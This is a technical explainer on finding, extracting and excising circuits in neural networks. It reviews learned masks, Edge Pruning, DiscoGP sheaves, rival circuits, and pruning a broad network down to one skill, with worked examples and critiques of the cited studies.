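The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply. The second formula stretches the result slightly past both ends and clips it back to that range, so a gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta_i = 0$, the gate is fully off 17% of the time, fully on 17% of the time, and in between the rest of the time. At $\theta_i = 3$, it is fully on 80% of the time and fully off only 1%.

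The original weights $\phi$ stay frozen. Training changes only the $\theta$ values, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(f(x;\,\phi \odot z),\,y)\big] + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0),$$

where $\phi \odot z$ means that every weight is multiplied by its gate. The first term is the error on the task. The second is the expected number of gates that are not fully off, and it has a slope because the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with $\theta_i$. A weight keeps its gate open only if closing it would raise the error by more than the penalty $\lambda$ saves. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training and raised it steadily over the next half, so that the search first learned the task and then shrank the subnetwork.

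After training, gates above a threshold are set to 1 and the rest to 0. This rounding can hurt performance. If a thousand gates have settled at 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the network has been using 40% of each corresponding weight, and rounding removes those weights entirely. Performance therefore has to be measured again with the rounded mask.

### Masks on connections

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on the connections between parts instead. Ordinarily every part reads the same residual stream. In Edge Pruning, each part reads its own mixture of the earlier parts' outputs:

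$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big).$$

Here $y_j$ is part $j$'s output on the prompt, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on an altered prompt with a different correct answer, and $z_{ji}$ is the gate on the connection from $j$ to $i$. Each part receives a different sum, so the program must store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes a lot of memory.

On name completion with many templates in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method to match the full model's output equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.88 million connections between parts. The model evaluated logical expressions, given either an instruction or a few worked examples. In each case, a circuit with about 1,500 connections (0.04% of the total) performed as well as the full model.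 The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's connections.

As with any resample ablation, the removed connections still carry whatever the two prompts have in common, and the full model has to run on the altered prompt to supply it. The result therefore doesn't show that 0.04% of CodeLlama can evaluate logical expressions on its own.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) returned to masking parts, but at several scales at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons. Closing a block's gate also closes every gate inside it. The method needed 6.3 GB of memory on GPT-2 small, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. For name completion, the mask kept 21 of the 144 heads and all 12 MLP blocks, though a third of the neurons inside those blocks could be removed.

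García-Carrasco and colleagues' smallest name-completion model, by contrast, has room for at most about five MLP blocks. They used one template and replaced the outputs of removed components with averages, while Haider and colleagues used 30 templates and values from altered prompts. The two searches also worked differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference in size. Still, a circuit's size may depend on the prompts and method used to find it, as well as on the model.

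### DiscoGP and the sheaf

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* that, for nearly all purposes, a circuit is worth finding only if it can run by itself. They use the term "sheaf", unrelated to its meaning in mathematics, for a subset of a model's connections and weights that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when run in isolation. They isolate it by zero ablation, which sets everything outside the subset to zero instead of substituting average activations or activations from a second prompt.

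DiscoGP learns one mask for the weights and another for the connections at the same time, using a loss with three terms. The gates in these masks are already rounded to 0 or 1 when the network runs during training, and only the gradient calculation treats them as continuous, so the final rounding causes no unexpected change in the network's behavior.

The fidelity loss rewards the subnetwork for giving the same answer $\hat{y}_i$ as the full model:

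$$L_{\text{fidelity}} = -\sum_i \log p_m(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i).$$

The completeness loss concerns the remainder, which is what is left of the network after removing the subnetwork. The mask $\tilde{m}$ for the remainder is the mask $m$ with every setting reversed. With $K$ possible answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$,

$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log p_{\tilde{m}}(y_k \mid x_i).$$

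This loss is smallest when the remainder gives all answers the same probability. With two answers, the loss per example is 0.69 if the remainder splits probability evenly between them, and 2.31 if it assigns 99% to the right answer. The loss is also 2.31 if it assigns 99% to the wrong answer, because the remainder evidently still contains information about which answer is right.

The sparsity loss is the average openness of the gates, taken separately over weights and connections. If $l_i$ is the trainable number behind gate $i$,

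$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{|m_\theta|}\sum_{i \in \theta}\sigma(l_i) + \frac{1}{|m_E|}\sum_{i \in E}\sigma(l_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $E$ for the connections. DiscoGP minimises $L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$, and the two constants set the balance.

The completeness loss is meant for cases like Wang and colleagues' two parallel circuits. Optimising for fidelity and sparsity alone would tend to keep only one of them. Adding the completeness loss brings the other into the subnetwork too, which makes the result more suitable for excision.

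Across grammar, name-completion and factual tasks on GPT-2 small, Yu and colleagues report that sheaves keep 93 to 100% of performance with roughly 1 to 7% of the weights and connections. On name completion, the sheaf had 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the connections and got every answer right, while the rest of the model scored 49.2%, about chance. Circuits from two older methods, one that removes connections greedily and one that ranks them by gradient, scored 51.6% and 58.3% when run alone with zero ablation. Those methods select the most important connections, which may not work on their own. Even without the joint design, learned masks scored 100% when applied only to connections and 98.4% when applied only to weights.

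For factual questions, the 93% was measured on the examples used to train the masks. Yu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of 12 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's native language, using only questions that GPT-2 answers correctly. On new questions about the same relations, accuracy averaged about 78%. It was 95.6% for naming the continent a place lies on, but 57.7% for naming the region a city is the capital of. They expected a gap, because different facts seem to depend on different small groups of neurons. Training gives a mask no incentive to keep the weights that store facts missing from its examples, so a handful of examples can't define a sheaf for "knowing capitals".

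The remainder's low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the masks were trained to produce it. Putting parts that every task needs into the sheaf is one way to lower that score. Yu and colleagues tested each remainder only on the sheaf's own task, so their results don't establish that the sheaf is specific to that task.

A sheaf is also awkward to deploy because it consists of single weights scattered across large matrices, and ordinary hardware multiplies a matrix of mostly zeros about as slowly as a dense one. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore deleted whole heads and blocks, which is coarser but speeds up the model immediately.

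### Combining subnetworks

If subnetworks behave like modules, combining two of them should produce a model with both abilities. Masks make this easy to try, because the union of two masks keeps every part that either mask keeps.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this with a transformer of 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings of symbols. They learned a mask over single activations for each of ten operations, with mean ablation for the rest. The circuits kept between 13% of the activations, for copying a string, and 39%, for putting a second string before the first. They then joined pairs of circuits, with these results:

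| Circuit | Repeat the string | Reverse it | Echo its last symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Union of both | 69% | 10% | 78% |

The union could perform an operation that neither circuit could perform alone, but could barely perform one that the reverse circuit performed almost perfectly. Similarly, joining the circuits for reversing and for swapping the first and last symbols gave 33% accuracy on moving the first symbol to the end, but accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 45%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a different operation that the model can perform.

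The averages probably matter as well. A union needs values for the parts that both masks switch off, and Mondorf and colleagues took them from the first circuit. In the union above, the reverse circuit therefore ran with averages from repeating, although training had fitted it to averages from reversing. If the averages do matter, the circuit depended on constants that its mask doesn't include.

Yu and colleagues had more success with unions of sheaves, where the missing parts are set to zero. They combined sheaves, two at a time, for six kinds of grammatical agreement, and accuracy on each task stayed between 80% and 100%. Zero ablation avoids the choice of which averages to use, but these tasks also resemble each other much more than repeating and reversing do, so it's unclear which difference matters.

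### Moving parts between models

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, tried to transplant an ability from one model to another, which must have the same layout. For each weight matrix, they compared how strongly its output responded to the same mathematics problems in the two models. They then copied the 8 to 128 matrices whose responses differed most from the better model into the worse one, with no training afterwards.

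In one experiment, a transplant from an instruction-tuned version of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised the share of problems that the untuned version solved from 6% to 14%. The donor solved 30%. In transplants between two generations of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the largest gain was from 16% to 26%, with a donor that solved 30%.

There were only 50 problems, so the rise from 6% to 14% is four more correct answers. Yoon and colleagues ran one random seed and chose the number of matrices that scored best on the same 50 problems, which favours lucky results. They also didn't compare against copying randomly chosen matrices. The models in each pair are closely related, and copying every matrix would nearly turn the recipient into the donor, so a partial copy might perform somewhere between the two even if no matrix were specific to mathematics. After the transplant they tested only mathematics,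 so their claim that the recipient keeps its other abilities is unsupported.

### Why nobody finds the smallest subnetwork

All the searches above are shortcuts. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, which gives $2^{156}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible subnetworks. There is a proof that we can't expect any algorithm to avoid checking them all in every case. The number of candidates doesn't establish this by itself, since clever algorithms can often solve a problem without checking every candidate.

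Suppose a network has a row of source neurons, a row of detectors and an output neuron. A detector is active if at least one source connected to it is active, and the output is active only if all the detectors are. Keeping the output active with as few neurons as possible requires keeping every detector and the smallest set of sources that reaches them all. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, and one that did would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

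A one-pass search can keep more sources than necessary. Suppose there are four detectors, and source A reaches detectors 1 and 2, B reaches 3 and 4, C reaches 1 and 3, D reaches 2, and E reaches 4. The smallest set that reaches all four detectors is A and B. A search that tests the sources in alphabetical order deletes A, because C and D still reach its detectors, and then deletes B, because C and E still reach its detectors. It can't delete any of the remaining sources, so it keeps three instead of two.

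Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many circuit-discovery problems for multilayer perceptrons. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is computationally hard even for a single input, and many versions of the search remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier to search. But finding a small subnetwork doesn't guarantee that no smaller or quite different one exists.

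More modest goals are easy to meet, such as finding a sufficient subnetwork with at least one part that it can't do without. If the parts are deleted one at a time, in any order, some deletion must turn a working network into one that fails, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Such a deletion can be found by testing the halfway mark and halving the remaining range each time, which takes 18 tests for a model with 229,376 neurons. The subnetwork left just before that deletion meets the goal, but it may be far larger than necessary.

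### Masks on random weights

A search with millions of gates can also succeed too easily. Suppose four connections with random weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 carry the same signal to a neuron, and a task needs a total weight of 0.5. Deleting the fourth connection makes the total exactly 0.5 without any training. With many random weights, masking can produce a large part of a working network in this way.

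In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to speech models, including Wav2Vec 2.0, on the task of identifying which of 15 vowels a recording contained. When both the model and its output layer had random, fixed weights, training only the mask gave 74.3% accuracy on new recordings, compared with about 7% for guessing. The complete pretrained model with a trained output layer reached only 55.3%, and a masked version of it reached 85.6%.

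The search had therefore built a vowel classifier from noise, and it beat the pretrained model by 19 points. The masked pretrained model did better still, but much of its accuracy may also come from the choice of mask. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training a mask gives the model some capacity to adapt, much as fine-tuning does.

Cao and colleagues had already proposed a control for this in 2021, which is to run the same search on a model whose weights have been reset to random values. A good method should score high on the pretrained model and low on the reset one. The gap is 11 points on vowels and 24 points on identifying one of 24 consonants, where the pretrained model scores 81.2% and the reset one 57.6%. Pretraining therefore contributes something that the mask alone can't create.

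The gap shows only that the pretrained weights are better for building a subnetwork. The full model might do the task another way, or not do it at all. A task can also have several circuits that share few parts, and the search returns just one. Researchers working with weight-sparse transformers add a stricter control by running the search on a nonsense task.

Cao and colleagues' other safeguard is to limit how much information the mask can hold. They measured this in bits and reduced it by letting many weights share one gate. A mask over GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks takes 156 bits. Naming one of 15 vowels takes 3.9 bits, so this mask could memorise at most 40 answers. A mask with one gate for each of the 85 million weights could memorise more than 20 million. García-Carrasco and colleagues' coarse cuts therefore leave little room to create a new ability, while a sheaf needs the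 random-weight control and a test on new examples before we can credit its ability to the original model.

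## Whether a task has one circuit and a circuit one task

A subnetwork can pass a sufficiency test even if quite different parts of the model could do the same task, and even if its own parts also serve many other tasks. Both situations cause problems when excising the subnetwork, though not necessarily when extracting it.

### An audit of six tasks

Li and Subramani measured how consistent and how specific circuits are in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

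For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and took the highest-scoring 10% as that example's circuit. A part belongs to the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers, averaged over all examples. Suppose three examples have the circuits ABCD, ABCE and ABFG, where each letter is a part. The task's circuit is ABC, which covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, respectively, so reuse is 67%.

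They used two gradient-based scoring methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original prompt and an altered one, so that a flat slope at one point distorts the score less. RelP treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants in the backward pass. They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured the specificity gap on 200 new examples per task. This gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is.

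| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks barely change between examples or even between tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for science questions would typically hurt addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so using zero as the replacement value doesn't explain the result.

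The neuron circuits are far more specific, but they contain only the few neurons that recur. The top 10% of neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000 per example. A reuse of 3.9% means that only about 900 to 1,400 of them belong to the task's circuit, and the rest vary between examples. Ablating the recurring neurons damaged their own task much more than others, except that ablating the name-completion circuit had no effect on name completion.

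Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's values as a larger set of rarely active features, which should help with superposition. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. These models all have at most about four billion parameters, and none of the tasks requires a long answer, so the results may differ for larger models or tasks with longer answers.

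### Shared MLP blocks and disagreeing methods

Specificity is low mainly because the circuits of heads and MLP blocks consist largely of the same MLP blocks. The two Gemma models each have 26 layers, with eight heads and one MLP block per layer, or 234 parts. The top 10% is 23 parts, and with EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the circuits in one model and 98.5% in the other. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, so circuits for different tasks are almost bound to be nearly identical. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is also likely to fail at every task. The random control should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but too few remain outside the circuit, so the necessity scores for these two models are probably too high.

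Heads outnumber MLP blocks by more in the other models, but the pattern holds. In one Llama model, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three heads, one mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

Li and Subramani tested whether they could disable one task and spare others by ablating only the parts of its circuit that the tasks didn't share. They used stricter circuits, which contained only parts that appeared in every example. The ablations generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the target task. Addition was the exception. When its unshared parts were ablated, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

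Which parts were in a circuit also depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

The way two circuits are compared can make them look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights held at zero, and found an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' listing order, which was the same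 for both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

### Rival circuits for name completion

Different methods might find different circuits because one of them is wrong. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue instead that a task has many valid circuits, and they searched for them deliberately. They used DiscoGP, the learned-mask method for finding subnetworks that run alone under zero ablation, and applied it only to connections. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

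$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set that earlier sheaves already use, and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how open the gate on connection $e$ is. The penalty for reusing a connection is higher than for opening a new one, so the search reuses a connection only if the alternatives are clearly worse.

This produced two sheaves for name completion in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. Both were 100% accurate. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many. On eight other sets of grammar and code-completion prompts, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11% and were 91 to 100% accurate.

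The two name-completion sheaves overlapped much more in their parts (heads and MLP blocks) than in their connections. Each used about 70% of the parts, and 64% of the parts used by either sheaf were used by both, compared with about 54% expected by chance. The sheaves therefore mostly connect the same parts differently, so an engineer who can delete only whole parts can't separate them.

Chen and colleagues then found 20 sheaves for name completion, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core, but random sets the size of these sheaves would almost certainly share no connections, and the search avoided reusing connections. The 11 connections alone also gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

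Three connections were enough for 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from the head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to in the full model. The three connections supply what the head copies but not the information that determines where it attends, so it probably attends to all earlier tokens equally. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more. If this explanation is right, the subnetwork finds the answer by counting names, unlike the full model. The test can't detect this difference because it compares only the scores of the two names.

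Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who tested the connections one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

Chen and colleagues prohibited all three connections and split the sentences by the order of the names. They found one sheaf that reached 80% on prompts like "Mary and John … John" and another that did so on prompts like "John and Mary … John". They conclude that no connection is indispensable. This holds for each half of the task, but they found no single sheaf that reached 80% on the whole task without the three connections.

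### Why rivals might be common

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that large networks should contain many rival circuits:

1. Approximate each connection's effect on the logits as a fixed amount, so that a subset's effect is the sum over its connections.
2. Divide the possible sums into small bins. If there are more subsets than bins, at least two subsets fall into the same bin and have nearly the same effect.
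3. If a bin contains enough subsets, at least two of them must have few connections in common.
4. A small change in the logits doesn't change the answer if the top answer leads by a large enough margin, so both subsets give the same answers.

Let $E$ now stand for the number of connections, $s$ for the size of each subset, $B$ for the largest effect of any one connection, $\delta$ for the width of a bin, and $D$ for the number of logits per example times the number of examples. Two subsets must share a bin if

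$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

The right-hand side grows exponentially with the number of examples. The proof uses one connection per head or MLP block, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small and at most about $10^{47}$ subsets. With 100 bins for each logit and two logits per example, twelve examples give $10^{48}$ bins, more than the number of subsets, so the guarantee no longer holds. Counting all of the roughly 32,500 connections in the experiments would extend the guarantee to several hundred examples.

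The proof also assumes that two subsets sharing a bin stay close to the full model. Sharing a bin only makes them behave like each other, and both could give the wrong answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for rival circuits than the proof is.

### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits with different connections may still compute the answer in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should output the target next. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixed control. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested connections one at a time and removed each one if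 resample ablating it barely changed the output.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37, but repeated extractions from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. The difference between the two overlaps was statistically reliable but small in all five models.

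To test whether connections found in only one band were specialised for it, the researchers added them to the connections found in all five conditions. Specialised connections should mainly help with words from their own band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

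The circuits also had a large common core. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictest core and the full circuit. Heads known to perform copying were concentrated in the strictest core. When the researchers inserted activations from one band while these models processed another, the output followed the inserted word at least 94% of the time.

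A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The same tests detected the difference between the two mechanisms.

These results suggest that many differences between extracted circuits come from arbitrary choices between interchangeable connections. They don't rule out Chen and colleagues' view, since copying a rare word and copying a common one require the same steps. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares sheaves by their connections and answers, which can't establish that two sheaves use different mechanisms. That requires further tests, such as swapping their internal activations.

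### Several mechanisms under one task name

Whether a circuit works on another variant of the same task can depend more on the question's form than on its wording. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant about as well as the other's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

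One task was to remember which item is in which box. A prompt might say that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and have the model finish a sentence about the contents of box D. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a sufficiency score of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred steadily less well as the positions moved further apart, so a circuit extracted from short lists could fail on long ones.

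One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or they may only partly overlap. The overlap between circuits doesn't resolve this. Pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between the interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and circuit sizes differ, but evidently no fixed level of overlap separates one mechanism from two.

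Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each example, clusters examples whose important connections are similar, and extracts one circuit per cluster. It separated different tasks without using task labels. It also mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other 129 pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

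### Choosing a subnetwork to keep

An extracted subnetwork needs to perform well on the inputs it will receive, but it doesn't have to be unique or work like the full model. The danger is that several subnetworks can look equally good on the test data and behave differently on other inputs. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) showed this in a version of BERT, an older language model, that was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Word overlap is a useful shortcut on ordinary examples of this task, but it fails on trick pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

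In one study, researchers learned 12 masks from different random starting points, each removing half of the model's attention heads and MLP layers. All 12 subnetworks came within about 3% of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples. On one type of trick example, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. When the masks removed 70% of the heads and layers, the subnetworks still got about 75% of ordinary examples right, but almost none could handle any of the trick examples.

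The extraction data should include difficult cases. In the largest Pythia model, circuits extracted from the two bands of rarer words scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The circuits from rarer words were also somewhat larger, which probably explains much of their advantage.

The exact choice of connections matters less if one keeps whole parts, because all the connections between them stay too. In the largest Pythia model, with resample ablation, keeping every outgoing connection from the parts in the strictest core gave accuracy 85 points higher than keeping only the selected connections. With zero ablation, however, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance, so these circuits would not work as separate models.

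### Deleting every route

Excision is harder because the engineer has to disable every subnetwork that could perform the unwanted function. A test can suggest that excision has worked even when most of another such subnetwork remains. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two sheaves from GPT-2 small, the rest of the model scored 46%, about the same as guessing. But it still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second sheaf, which had scored 100% alone.

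The low score has at least two possible explanations. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both sheaves, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second sheaf, which the search had optimised to run with everything else set to zero. In the second case the ability is still there, and another mask or perhaps a little training could recover it.

A more thorough approach is to repeat the search after each deletion until it finds nothing that works. But the result depends on the examples used. With the three core connections prohibited, a search on all the name-completion sentences found no good sheaf, although separate searches on the two name orders each found one. The remaining model therefore needs a separate search for each form of the task, and Rai and colleagues' clustering could help identify the forms.

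Deleting every route may also damage functions that depend on the same parts. Bhaskar and colleagues found nine attention heads in all of their BERT subnetworks, including those that failed on the trick sentences. Four of these heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, so they seemed to implement the word-overlap shortcut. Yet BERT did much worse on the trick sentences without the nine heads, apparently because the heads that help with these sentences build on the output of the shortcut heads.

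Removing a complex ability may do little damage to the simpler ones it builds on. Four of Sheng and Fu's nine Lean tasks require a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. The other five combine rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit for each task and identified the parts of each combined-task circuit that were in none of the circuits for its component rules. When they ablated these parts in a model with 75% of its weights held at zero, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the corresponding simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

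This is better specificity than Li and Subramani found for heads and MLP blocks, but the conditions were favourable. The model was small, had mostly zero weights and had learned only these proofs, and the intervention was tested on a single training seed. The ablated parts were by definition outside the simple tasks' circuits, so ablating them would be expected to affect those tasks less. When Sheng and Fu compared equally sized sets of extra and ordinary parts from the same layers, which set was more selective depended on the task. On at least one combined task, the model still got 94% of the proofs right without any of the extra parts, so the ablation had largely failed to remove that ability.

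## Pruning a broad network down to one skill

An engineer who wants a model for one narrow purpose can't always get it by training a small network on that purpose alone. Michaud and colleagues built a task on which this approach fails. They then tested how well pruning works, first on the same task and later on handwritten digits and Python code.

### A skill that needs broad training

The task is called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Every control bit has its own small group of task bits, and the groups don't overlap. The network must output the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on.

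Suppose there are three control bits and the task bits are 101 100 011, where each group of three belongs to one control bit, in order.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 100 011 | 5 | 1 |

The main experiment used four control bits, each with four task bits hidden among 64. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of 16 bits. This is very hard to learn because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits still guesses right only half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

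Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Of these, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million samples, even though only a fifth of the samples came from that task. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after two billion samples.

The likely explanation is that a network first learns the four small parities and then only has to find the parity of those four results. Networks with two hidden layers, which can do this in two steps, learned faster than networks with one. They also succeeded in 27 runs, compared with 19 for networks with one hidden layer, or 16 when that layer was widened to match the number of weights. But this explanation is incomplete, because the 19 successes show that the simple tasks also help networks without a second hidden layer in which to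 combine the results.

The task is contrived, as the researchers themselves say, and many narrow systems can learn from narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to train on a large collection of text. But if a skill depends on others in this way, one may have to train a broad network first and then prune it down to that skill.

### Keeping one parity skill and losing another

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six simple parity tasks and two combined ones. Skill A combines the first three simple tasks, and skill B combines the other three. The two skills share no task bits, so a network could in principle use separate neurons for them. The researchers aimed to prune the networks to keep skill A and remove skill B.

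They gave each neuron an ablation score on A and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy on A fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of recovery training on A could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too little training to learn A from scratch, so much of the mechanism for A must have survived the pruning. Unfortunately, even when they pruned as far as they could while still getting A back to 98% accuracy, a little training could often bring back some of B.

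The outcome varied between networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. In some, pruning for A permanently removed B. In others, the two were entangled, and some neurons had high ablation scores on tasks from both sets. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate, so chance presumably determines how many neurons they share. Pruning that cleanly separates two skills in one network may therefore not do so in another with the same architecture and training data.

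To separate the skills, the researchers trained the network further on A alone, with a penalty called group lasso. Let $\theta$ be all the weights and $G$ the set of weight groups $g$, one for each neuron. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim A}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g\in G}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The square root is the length of the group's weight vector. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 has length 5 and adds 5 to the penalty. If two neurons share the same total of squared weights equally, each has length 3.54 and together they add 7.07, so the penalty is lower when a function is concentrated in few neurons. The pull towards zero also doesn't weaken as a neuron shrinks. Going from length 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the penalty as much as going from 5.1 to 5.0, whereas a penalty on squared lengths would fall by 0.03 in the first case and 1.01 in the second.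 A neuron that does little for A therefore shrinks all the way to zero.

After 10,000 training steps with $\lambda = 0.001$, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing A, and they couldn't recover B at any level of pruning. The penalty kept pushing weights that served only B towards zero, and there were no examples of B to counteract it. Some of the effect may be ordinary forgetting from training only on A. In either case, pruning could cleanly separate A from B only after this further training had reorganised the network.

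### Even digits

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The broad network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of all digits in the test set. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits. Michaud and colleagues compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy.

Some of the small networks were trained from scratch, and others were distilled from the broad network. Distillation divided the logits by 20 before converting them to probabilities. If the logit for the digit 4 is 20 higher than the logit for the digit 6, their probabilities differ by a factor of almost 500 million without the division and 2.7 with it. The smaller gap lets the small network also learn which wrong answers score higher than others.

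They also pruned the broad network in two ways. In the first, they trained with a group lasso penalty, deleted each neuron once its length fell below 0.05, and dropped the penalty when the network was small enough. In the second, they deleted the neurons with the lowest attribution scores, which are gradient-based estimates of ablation scores, and then ran recovery training.

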